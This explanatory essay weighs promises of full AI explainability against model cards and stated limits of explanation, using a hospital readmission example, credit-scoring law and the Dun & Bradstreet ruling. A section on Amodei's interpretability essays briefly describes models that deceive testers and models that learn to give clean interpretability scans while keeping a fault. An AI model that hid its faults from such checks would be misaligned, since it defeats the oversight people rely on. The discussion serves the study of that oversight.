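# Model documentation and stated limits of explanation as alternatives to promises of full explainability

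## What explaining a model means, and what documenting it means

An AI model is a calculation that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Models now contribute to medical, financial and legal decisions. The people who buy them, regulate them or are affected by the results often ask developers to promise full explainability, meaning a complete, faithful and understandable account of every output.

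Instead of promising full explainability, some developers publish a model card, a structured document on the model's intended use, test results and limitations. They add a stated limit of explanation, a written account of which outputs they can explain, by what method and how faithfully, and which they cannot. They also set review checkpoints, dates or events at which someone must recheck the model and its documentation.

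Inconsistent vocabulary makes the two offers hard to compare. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. The paper notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) roughly reverses the two terms. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, "interpretability" concerns whether the output is understandable and helpful to its user. A buyer who sees "explainable" in a contract therefore learns very little from it unless the vendor specifies what it will explain and to whom.

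### A hospital and two scores

A hypothetical hospital wants to know which patients are likely to be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. *Heterogeneity-Aware Regression with Nonparametric Estimation and Structured Selection for Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2025) puts the cost of such readmissions at more than $26 billion a year.

For some years the hospital's nurses have used the LACE index, a real points table. *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* (El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2017) tested a modified version at a hospital in Toronto. A patient gets points for length of stay, an acute admission, other illnesses and emergency department visits in the past six months. The maximum is 19, and 10 or more counts as high risk. Suppose a woman of 78 with heart failure came in as an emergency, stayed five days and had visited the emergency department twice in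 the previous six months. She gets 4 points for the stay, 3 for the acute admission, 2 for the heart failure and 2 for the visits. Her total is 11, so a nurse puts her on the list for follow-up calls.

A vendor now offers a neural network as a replacement. It passes 400 fields of the patient's record through many layers of simple arithmetic, with settings learned from past cases. For the same woman, it estimates a 34 per cent chance of readmission, compared with 12 per cent for the average patient. The hospital asks why, and the vendor could answer in several quite different ways.

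### Ways of explaining a score

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one output, such as why this woman got 34 per cent, and global if it covers the whole model, such as what the network generally does with emergency visits. Developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, while a customer whom a bank has refused credit wants a local one. In the hospital, the director who decides whether to buy the network mostly wants a global explanation, as a regulator would, while the woman and her nurse want a local one.

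A reader can answer both questions from the points table, by seeing how it treats every possible patient and by adding up one patient's points. That makes it an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its calculation. Short decision trees are also inherently interpretable, as are additive models, which fit a separate curve to each input and add up the resulting values. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes an additive model of the risk of dying from pneumonia in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor looking at the model could notice this, suspect that the data lacked some factor that goes along with asthma, and have the developer add it. A neural network could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

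Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that one definition can settle how simple a model must be to count as interpretable, because the answer depends on the field and models lie on a spectrum. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their cautionary example is attention, a component of language models that some researchers thought directly showed the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on this.

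The vendor's network is a black box, a term Rudin uses both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. The hospital may well face both problems. The vendor could easily end the secrecy by opening its files, but the 400 inputs and the layers of arithmetic would be just as hard to understand. The vendor can still supply a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact and which may or may not match what the network did.

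The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among the members of a team. It estimates how much the prediction changes, on average, when each input is added to various combinations of the others. For the woman, it might start from the average of 12 per cent, add 10 points for heart failure, 8 for the emergency visits and 6 for the length of stay, then subtract 2 because she lives with a relative, giving 34 per cent. A nurse can read this in seconds, but it doesn't show her how the network combined those facts, for instance whether the visits counted for so much only because of the heart failure.

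Another approach is to build a simple stand-in for the network, called a surrogate. LIME, a widely used method, makes slightly altered copies of the woman's record, runs the network on each and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula therefore holds only for patients much like her. A vendor could also fit a surrogate for the whole model, such as a new points table that reproduces the network's scores across ten thousand past patients.

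A stand-in has to be checked for fidelity, meaning how closely its explanation matches what the original model does, as measured by a stated test. The usual test counts how often the two models' predictions agree. If they agree on 90 per cent of patients, Rudin argues, then a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody can tell in advance which tenth. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation can be false. The new points table might match the network on nearly every patient by giving points for age, although the network never uses age and responds to illnesses that become more common with age. Rudin gives the example of a criminal-risk model that uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and a stand-in that matches its predictions but uses the defendant's race.

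Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the result, without describing the calculation. If the woman had made one emergency visit instead of two, she would have fallen below the hospital's threshold for a follow-up call.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as having three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. At the hospital, a researcher might find a group of internal units that seems to track failing kidneys, switch it off, and see whether the scores of kidney patients change while other patients' scores stay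 the same. The results can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a technique for analyzing waves. Its investigators understood this only in retrospect.

### Explaining, disclosing, and showing that it works

All of these methods address why an output occurred. People often ask for "explainability" when they instead want to know how the developer built and tested the model, or whether it works. Because the explanation was perfect in the Toronto trial of LACE, the trial shows how much these three kinds of information can differ.

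Any nurse could recompute any score, but the managers had changed what one of the letters meant. They wanted to start planning for discharge on the day of admission, when nobody yet knows how long the patient will stay, so they awarded the length-of-stay points for an earlier admission within the past 30 days. Under that version, the woman of 78 would lose 4 points if she had no earlier admission in that period, which would lower her score from 11 to 7 and take her off the high-risk list. The arithmetic on her chart would look just as clear as before. A newcomer could learn that the two scores measure different things only from a document on how the hospital had adapted the tool.

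El Morr and colleagues report a C statistic of 0.632, which is the chance that a patient who was readmitted had a higher score than one who was not. A coin toss would give 0.5, and the original index reached 0.684 in a younger population. The high-risk group was readmitted more often, at 23.9 per cent against 10.6, so the score had some predictive value. However, the hospital's readmission rates did not change significantly after the tool was introduced. Explaining individual scores would not have revealed these results, which came from counting outcomes across 3,855 admissions.

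Writers on the subject make these distinctions, though not always in the same way. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, because a system can describe how it reached a decision accurately or inaccurately, whether or not the decision was correct. Yet the report's definition of an explanation is broad enough to include a model card. Debevoise likewise lists five kinds of explainability, three of which (process, design and data) amount to disclosure about how people built and used the system. A vendor that gives the hospital a good model card can therefore truthfully call its product explainable under some definitions.

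### Three readings of "full explainability"

Suppose the vendor does mean the scores themselves. "We can fully explain every output" still has at least three readings.

Under the most demanding meaning of "explain", the vendor must give a complete causal account of every step from the 400 fields to the 34 per cent, in a form a person can follow. The points table meets this standard. For the network, completeness conflicts with being easy to follow. The vendor could print every multiplication, but nobody would understand the model any better for it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules. A shorter printout would leave something out. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model itself, which would make the original unnecessary.

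A second reading requires a faithful reason for each output. The reason may be partial, but it must be true of the calculation. If the vendor names heart failure as the main driver of the woman's score, then heart failure must have been the main driver. Jacovi and Goldberg think that even this standard, taken strictly, is a "unicorn". Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model did. They would rather have researchers measure *degrees* of faithfulness, by task or by region of the input. The vendor might then show that its reasons hold up well for heart patients and badly for surgical ones, and record this as a stated limit of explanation.

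On the last reading, an explanation only has to give the person affected a reason she understands, finds convincing and can act on. Jacovi and Goldberg call this quality plausibility, and they use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful to the model's reasoning. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. For a judge or a doctor who assumes the stated reason is the real one, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

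Vendors and policymakers rarely say which reading they intend, so one has to go by the wording. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) promises techniques that ensure every decision in the machine-learning process "can be traced and explained". Read literally, that means a complete causal account, and it can hardly mean less than a faithful reason for every output. The page names techniques including LIME and DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method. Both are post-hoc, and neither guarantees that its explanation matches how the model reached its output. If the hospital's vendor made that promise and delivered the list of percentage points, the hospital would have a plausible reason of unknown fidelity instead of the faithful one it was promised.

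Health policy tends to combine several requirements under the heading of transparency. B.C. Ministry of Health's *Responsible AI Policy Framework for the B.C. Health Sector* (2026) calls for users to understand how a model generates its outputs, validate the results and challenge recommendations. These require, respectively, a faithful explanation, evidence that the model works and an explanation someone can act on. The American Medical Association separates these requirements more clearly. The policy in its *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* requires an explanation of how a device arrived at its output, in terms that a qualified human can interpret and act on, and has independent parties determine whether a tool is explainable. The AMA also does not accept explainability as a substitute for other evidence of safety.

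The law requires less than a complete account. Debevoise reads the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as requiring a lender to give an applicant the specific reasons for a refusal, but not to show how it weighed every factor. Debevoise thinks most decisions by generative AI can already meet the standard we apply to human decision-makers. That seems optimistic, since the same guide concedes that a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate, so the lender would need another source for the main reasons. In Europe, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the scoring company used, and how, under the procedure "actually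 applied". It suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, but that merely handing over an algorithm would not be.

The usual promise in policy and sales material is a faithful reason for each output, in terms its recipient can use. That is much less than a complete causal account, but more than a feature attribution can provide when its fidelity hasn't been tested.

### Where the positions part

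People disagree about what the hospital should demand of its vendor. Those who insist on explanations hold that when a score can seriously affect someone's care, the vendor must give a faithful reason for it or supply a model simple enough to need none. Those who favour documentation with stated limits would let the hospital use a network it only partly understands, provided the vendor writes down what it can and cannot explain and commits to dates for rechecking this. Those who rely on testing and outside audit care mainly about how the network performs when examiners the developer does not control test it on patients the developer never saw.

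Much of the disagreement is about facts. If researchers can explain only a small part of a large network, insisting on explanations means doing without such networks in medicine, and how much is lost depends on how much better they predict than a points table. Documentation does little good if developers leave out unfavorable details or the hospital files the model card unread. Testing can also miss problems, because a model that has learned something like the asthma pattern can pass every test on past patients and fail when doctors start acting on its scores. Even if the facts were settled, the three camps would still disagree about whether the hospital owes a reason to a patient whom the network correctly leaves off the follow-up list.

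## The case for insisting on explanations

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would have the hospital reject the network unless the vendor could show that no simpler model performs as well. She argues that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that most high-stakes decisions don't need a black box. The second claim matters more to the hospital because, if it is true, the hospital loses no accuracy by insisting on a model that staff can follow, and the vendor has little argument for the network.

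### What is wrong with explaining a black box

The argument for the first claim is that any explanation simpler than the network must be wrong about some patients. Rudin concludes that if we cannot know whether a given explanation is correct, we cannot know whether to trust it or the model.

That conclusion seems too strong, since people find their way with street maps that are wrong in places. If the vendor measured fidelity by type of patient, as Jacovi and Goldberg's approach suggests, the nurse would know when to be careful. But she still wouldn't know whether the explanation in front of her was wrong, which is what she needs to know when deciding about one patient.

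A reader can also learn almost nothing from an accurate explanation. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Both show which part of the image affected the output, but not how the network used it. She would rather call such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

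Other objections concern the people who have to use a score. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The hospital's nurse would also need to know what the score covers if she learned that the 78-year-old woman couldn't afford her new tablets. With the points table, she could see that the score doesn't account for this and move the woman up the list. She couldn't tell whether one of the network's 400 fields already captured it.

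COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If the people who type them in get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), although many of the mistakes would barely change the score. According to Rudin, typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. A short rule gives a clerk much less to mistype, and a defendant can check it.

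Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some of the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too. An explanation that is too unreliable to justify a decision about one patient may therefore be good enough to find a fault in the model.

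### Whether simple models predict as well

Rudin rejects as a myth the common assumption that a model has to give up accuracy to become understandable. She singles out a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no units on either axis and is not based on data.

Her claim is narrower than the word "myth" implies. It mainly covers tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, previous arrests or days in hospital. Once someone has prepared such data properly, she reports, deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than a short list of rules or a simple weighted sum.

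Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets and records of cables going back to the 1890s. When the team ran different algorithms on the same fixed dataset, their performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from reading the models, which helped them notice and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. If that is typical, a readable model can end up more accurate than a black box because its developers can see what to fix.

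Rudin's best-known example is a three-rule rival to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. She reports that the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida.

This comparison is limited because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result shows that a secret questionnaire with more than 130 inputs did no better than three rules, but not that the best complex model would do no better. For that claim, she relies on other studies of reoffending, which found standard and interpretable machine-learning methods about equally accurate.

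A fairer test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO asked competitors to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes with explanations performed equally well on FICO's data. Her team won the competition's Recognition Prize with an additive model. This is good evidence for credit scoring, but much of the evidence comes from her own projects, and all of it dates from 2019 or earlier.

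Rudin also gives a general reason to expect the same result elsewhere. When data is limited, many different models may come within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a theory that may or may not hold. The argument is most convincing where outcomes are noisy, as readmissions are. Whether a patient comes back depends partly on falls, family circumstances and chance events that the data doesn't record, so there is less for a complicated model to capture.

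Somebody still has to find the simple model. The algorithm that produced the three rules looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list on a laptop might take until the end of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let the algorithm find the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds points tables by choosing a whole number between −10 and 10 for each input. Using either algorithm takes training that staff at many organisations lack. But Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

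The hospital should therefore be careful about which models it compares. LACE uses only four kinds of information and predicted readmissions rather weakly in Toronto. A network that beats LACE may not beat every points table, since an algorithm might build a much better table from the same 400 fields.

Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations compare black boxes with interpretable models. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. The hospital could put the weaker rule in its contract without waiting for legislation, and the result would fit on one line of a model card.

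Without such a rule, Rudin expects companies to go on selling black boxes, because it is hard to charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy. The company that profits may also suffer little harm when a prediction is wrong. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality readings from a proprietary model made by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that outsiders will never find out what went wrong, because the model was secret.

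In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) make this argument to regulators. They complain that policies call for explainability without specifying whether a model must be understandable by design or can be explained after the fact, and they want policymakers to settle this for each high-risk use. They also argue that explainability helps with regulators' other concerns, because someone who can see how a model works can better check whether it is fair, safe and robust. All three work for PolyML, a machine-learning start-up, and their paper showcases a new technique for building explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in what regulators decide.

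### Images and language

The argument is weaker when individual inputs mean nothing by themselves. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless to a reader, and Rudin accepts that interpretability has to mean something different for images. She and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the bird's head to one sparrow's head and its throat to another's, then add up the weighted similarities to reach an answer. These comparisons are the network's actual calculation, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a reader can see that it matched two throats but not whether it did so because of their colour, texture or lighting.

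Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply, have no interpretable equivalent. No points table can summarise a patient's notes or draft a discharge letter. Rudin's stricter rule would still allow these systems, because it bans a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists. She goes further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial written with a colleague, arguing that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it is unclear whether it ever is. A hospital that followed this advice would keep language models away from decisions about who gets care.

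A language model could still help by pulling facts out of a patient's notes, such as the number of recent falls, for a nurse to check before entering them in a points table. The decision would remain readable, but this only works for tasks that come down to a score. Witzel and colleagues wonder why nobody is challenging the lack of insight into language models, but they leave generative AI out of their own analysis because developers build and monitor it so differently.

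So the case for requiring a simple model is strong when someone wants to predict an outcome from a table of data, as the hospital does. But anyone who wants the same assurance about a language model must either do without the model or find a way to understand what happens inside it.

### Looking inside for faults

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argues for understanding what happens inside AI models. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, and his essay is more about danger than about fairness to individuals.

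Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a language model develops its own mechanisms during training, which Amodei compares to growing a plant. The developers choose the conditions, but they can't say exactly why the finished model picks one word over another. This makes some faults very hard to find by testing. For example, a model that had learned to deceive people might behave well whenever someone tested it. Amodei compares such tests to asking a person whether he is a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but isn't reliable.

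He wants developers to have something like a medical scan that would very likely find a wide range of problems. His list includes tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, flaws that let users trick a model past its safeguards, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He is asking for a selective global explanation, which a developer could provide without being able to account for every output.

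When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that matches a recognisable concept, such as hedging or hesitating. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The researchers had also traced a few sequences of features, including one that runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In another experiment, one team put a fault into a model for several other teams to find. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

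The essay gives two timetables for interpretability. Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Yet he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. On the slower timetable, reliable diagnosis would come several years too late.

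Even with a working scan, Amodei warns developers to be very hesitant about training a model on its own scan results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check. The model might learn to produce clean scans while keeping the fault.

Amodei, one of the most prominent advocates of understanding AI models, called that work urgent in his 2025 essay, but he did not want governments to make scans compulsory. He thought the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He proposed requiring documentation instead. Companies would have to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

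Amodei's proposals have since moved towards testing. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) calls for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and for governments to have the power to block a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warns that AI systems that help to build their successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and argues for slowing down. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), the essay names interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from the extra time.

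Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. The essay outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development generally. It does not list interpretability by name. Amodei seems to want explanations as much as he did in 2025, but he would have the law require mostly outside scrutiny.

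None of this would help the 78-year-old woman much. Even if a scan of the hospital's model found no sign of deception, she wouldn't know why her score was 34 per cent.

### A reason for the person affected

Some people insist on explanations for the sake of the person a decision affects. A loan applicant who doesn't know why a lender turned her down can't point out that it has the wrong address for her, or argue that the reason is unfair. On this view, the lender owes her a reason even if its model is very accurate, because the model may still be wrong about her.

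The Court of Justice of the European Union took this view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which arose from the refusal of the €10 phone contract. The customer, CK, went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, which had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" but had not explained enough for her to understand the score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the company had done its duty, although the company had disclosed nothing further.

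The information CK did receive also appeared to be false. It showed that she had very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The explanation she received apparently did not describe the calculation used to refuse her the contract.

A Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to reveal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the information.

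The Court of Justice of the European Union based its answer on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Some language versions use a word for "meaningful" that stresses usefulness and others one that stresses importance, and the judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, and that the company had to describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Their main reason was that the GDPR also gives people the right to contest such decisions, and a person can't make full use of that right without understanding the reasons for the decision.

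The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, so a complete causal account fails the legal test even when a company can give one. A merely plausible account also fails, because the company must explain what it "actually" did. If it had calculated the real score by some method other than equal weighting, it had to explain that method.

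The judges also held that a company must meet its duty to explain even when the operations are complex. This supports the case for insisting on explanations a good deal, since a company gets no exemption if it can't work out how its model used someone's data.

It doesn't follow that companies have to use simple models. The Court of Justice of the European Union thought a counterfactual might be enough, and a company can produce one for any black box by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. The answer will be true of the model even if nobody understands the calculation. Rudin argues that counterfactuals are not generally sufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the "smallest" change may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt might be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, for reasons missing from the lender's data.

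A company can't refuse all information by citing trade secrets. The judges found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An official may then see the formula while CK sees only the explanation, which gives someone outside the company at least a chance to notice if the two don't match.

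### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right when the organisation relies on the system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR provision on automated decisions covers those based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the final decision.

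Article 86 also has gaps. It covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, and it leaves out systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The hospital's patient may well have no claim under it. If a nurse makes the real decision about whom to call, the patient may have no claim under the GDPR's provision either.

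The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86, on the right to an explanation, applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. The proposal would keep the date for Article 86 but postpone the provisions that define a high-risk system, leaving the right with little to apply to in the meantime.

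American lenders have had a similar duty for decades under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they couldn't pick a reason from the sample form unless it was the real one. The bureau can withdraw guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but the duty would remain in the statute and the regulation.

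Amodei cites mortgage assessments as a case where the law blocks the use of models that nobody can see inside. This is only partly true. Neither American credit law nor the European rules demand full explainability, so citing them as a reason to promise it overstates what they require.

But a general statement of limits doesn't satisfy them either. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had published a document stating that it could explain its scores only by feature attribution, and that the attributions matched the model 85 per cent of the time. CK would have known how far to trust an explanation, but she still wouldn't have had one. She couldn't have found out whether the company had her old address or had confused her with someone else, so she would have had nothing specific to dispute. A company in that position has to find a method that gives true reasons for individual refusals or make those decisions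 in some other way.

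## The case for documentation with stated limits

People who favour documentation accept much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations, but they would still let the hospital use the network if the vendor stopped promising explanations it can't deliver.

Supporters of documentation with stated limits argue that nobody can yet fully explain every output of a complex model. A vendor that promises to will be tempted to supply something that looks like an explanation, whether or not it is true. The vendor could instead write down today what it can and can't explain. Outsiders could check that document against the facts, and customers or regulators could hold the vendor to it. Supporters therefore conclude that vendors should commit to such a document instead of promising full explainability.

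Most of these premises are empirical. Researchers can measure how much of a network they can explain, and so far they can explain only parts of the largest ones. There is less evidence about how vendors behave after making a promise, and about whether anyone can check and enforce a document. The conclusion also depends on a judgment that a modest commitment the vendor keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it breaks. Someone who thinks the 78-year-old woman has a right to the reason for her score may disagree, because she still doesn't get the reason when the vendor honestly states that it can't supply it.

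### Explanations that only look right

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) compare post-hoc explanations to a clerk guessing at a judge's reasons. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. Without asking the judge, the clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the reason was the lack of a diploma. On another morning the pattern might have been good behaviour, or even blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen call this kind of explanation "fool's gold". It placates the prisoner, and it could lead lawyers to waste time challenging a rule the judge never applied.

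Babic and Cohen think it would be more honest for the clerk to admit not knowing the judge's reasons, and to add that the decision was defensible on several grounds and that a diploma might have helped. That is close to a stated limit of explanation. However, they don't recommend model cards. They prefer inherently interpretable models where appropriate, and want people to accept openly that such models are sometimes less accurate.

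The comparison slightly understates what the software does. The clerk only looked at past decisions, but LIME and SHAP run the model again on altered inputs, which is more like asking the judge to reconsider the same case with one fact changed.

Babic and Cohen's other main example is an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to choose students by their grades and test scores. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. For each rejected applicant, LIME draws a straight line that roughly follows the nearest part of the curve, and the school presents that line as the explanation. Suppose the school rejects one applicant with a high test score and another with high grades. Each would have been admitted under the line used to explain the other's rejection. If the two compare explanations, they will see that the school can't have applied either rule to both of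 them.

Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere by design, but their sincerity depends on how the school presents them. Explanations for two applicants can differ and both be accurate, because each describes the model only near that applicant's scores. The school misleads an applicant only if it presents a rule that holds near her scores as the rule for everyone. If it told her that the explanation covers only applicants much like her, and how often it fails even for them, the explanation would be limited but true. The example therefore supports stating the limits of post-hoc explanations more than it supports abandoning them.

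This evidence shows that software can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, so a vendor under pressure can easily supply a bad explanation. It doesn't prove that promising full explainability makes vendors do so. IBM promises that every decision can be traced and supports this with methods that can't guarantee it, which is consistent with the claim. But this is only one example, and the claim remains a reasonable guess about incentives.

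### What bank supervisors could allow

Bank supervisors have had rules about models for years, so they have had to consider what to do with models that predict well but nobody can fully explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for these supervisors. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published it in September 2025 as Occasional Paper 24, though the views are the authors' own.

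Pérez-Cruz and colleagues draw on earlier research to list five defects in the methods that banks use to explain complex models. The table illustrates these defects with a hypothetical bank that has refused someone a loan.

| Defect | What can go wrong | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation doesn't match how the model reached its decision | The letter blames the applicant's income, but the model relied on her postcode |
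| Instability | A tiny change in the data produces a very different explanation | Two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 get different main reasons |
| Inability to generalise | An explanation fails for a wider group of people | Reasons that held for salaried customers are wrong for the self-employed |
| No ground truth | Nobody agrees how to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two methods give different reasons, and the bank can't show which is right |
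| Misleading explanations | A false explanation looks plausible | The reason sounds so sensible that nobody questions it |

The lack of a ground truth is also a problem for documentation. A surrogate can match a network's scores without computing them the same way, so readers can learn no more from a stated limit of explanation than the fidelity test behind it can measure.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on managing models from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many of the rules assume it. For example, senior managers must understand a model well enough to challenge it. The bank must document the model's theory, assumptions and logic, and independent staff must judge whether the model is conceptually sound. If supervisors interpret these rules strictly, a bank that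 uses a deep neural network will struggle to comply, because it can't conclusively trace an output to particular combinations of inputs.

The rules also become stricter as a model gets harder to explain. Banks have to rate each model's risk, and complexity raises the rating. A complex model used for an important purpose will therefore probably get a high rating and face more frequent and intensive checks, which it is poorly suited to pass.

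Models from outside suppliers make this worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used because the models came from third parties. Under the Emirati standards, a bank must treat a third-party model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on the paper, concludes that strict application of such rules effectively prohibits the most advanced models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write more cautiously that complex models may fail to meet the guidelines, so supervisors could disallow them for regulatory purposes.

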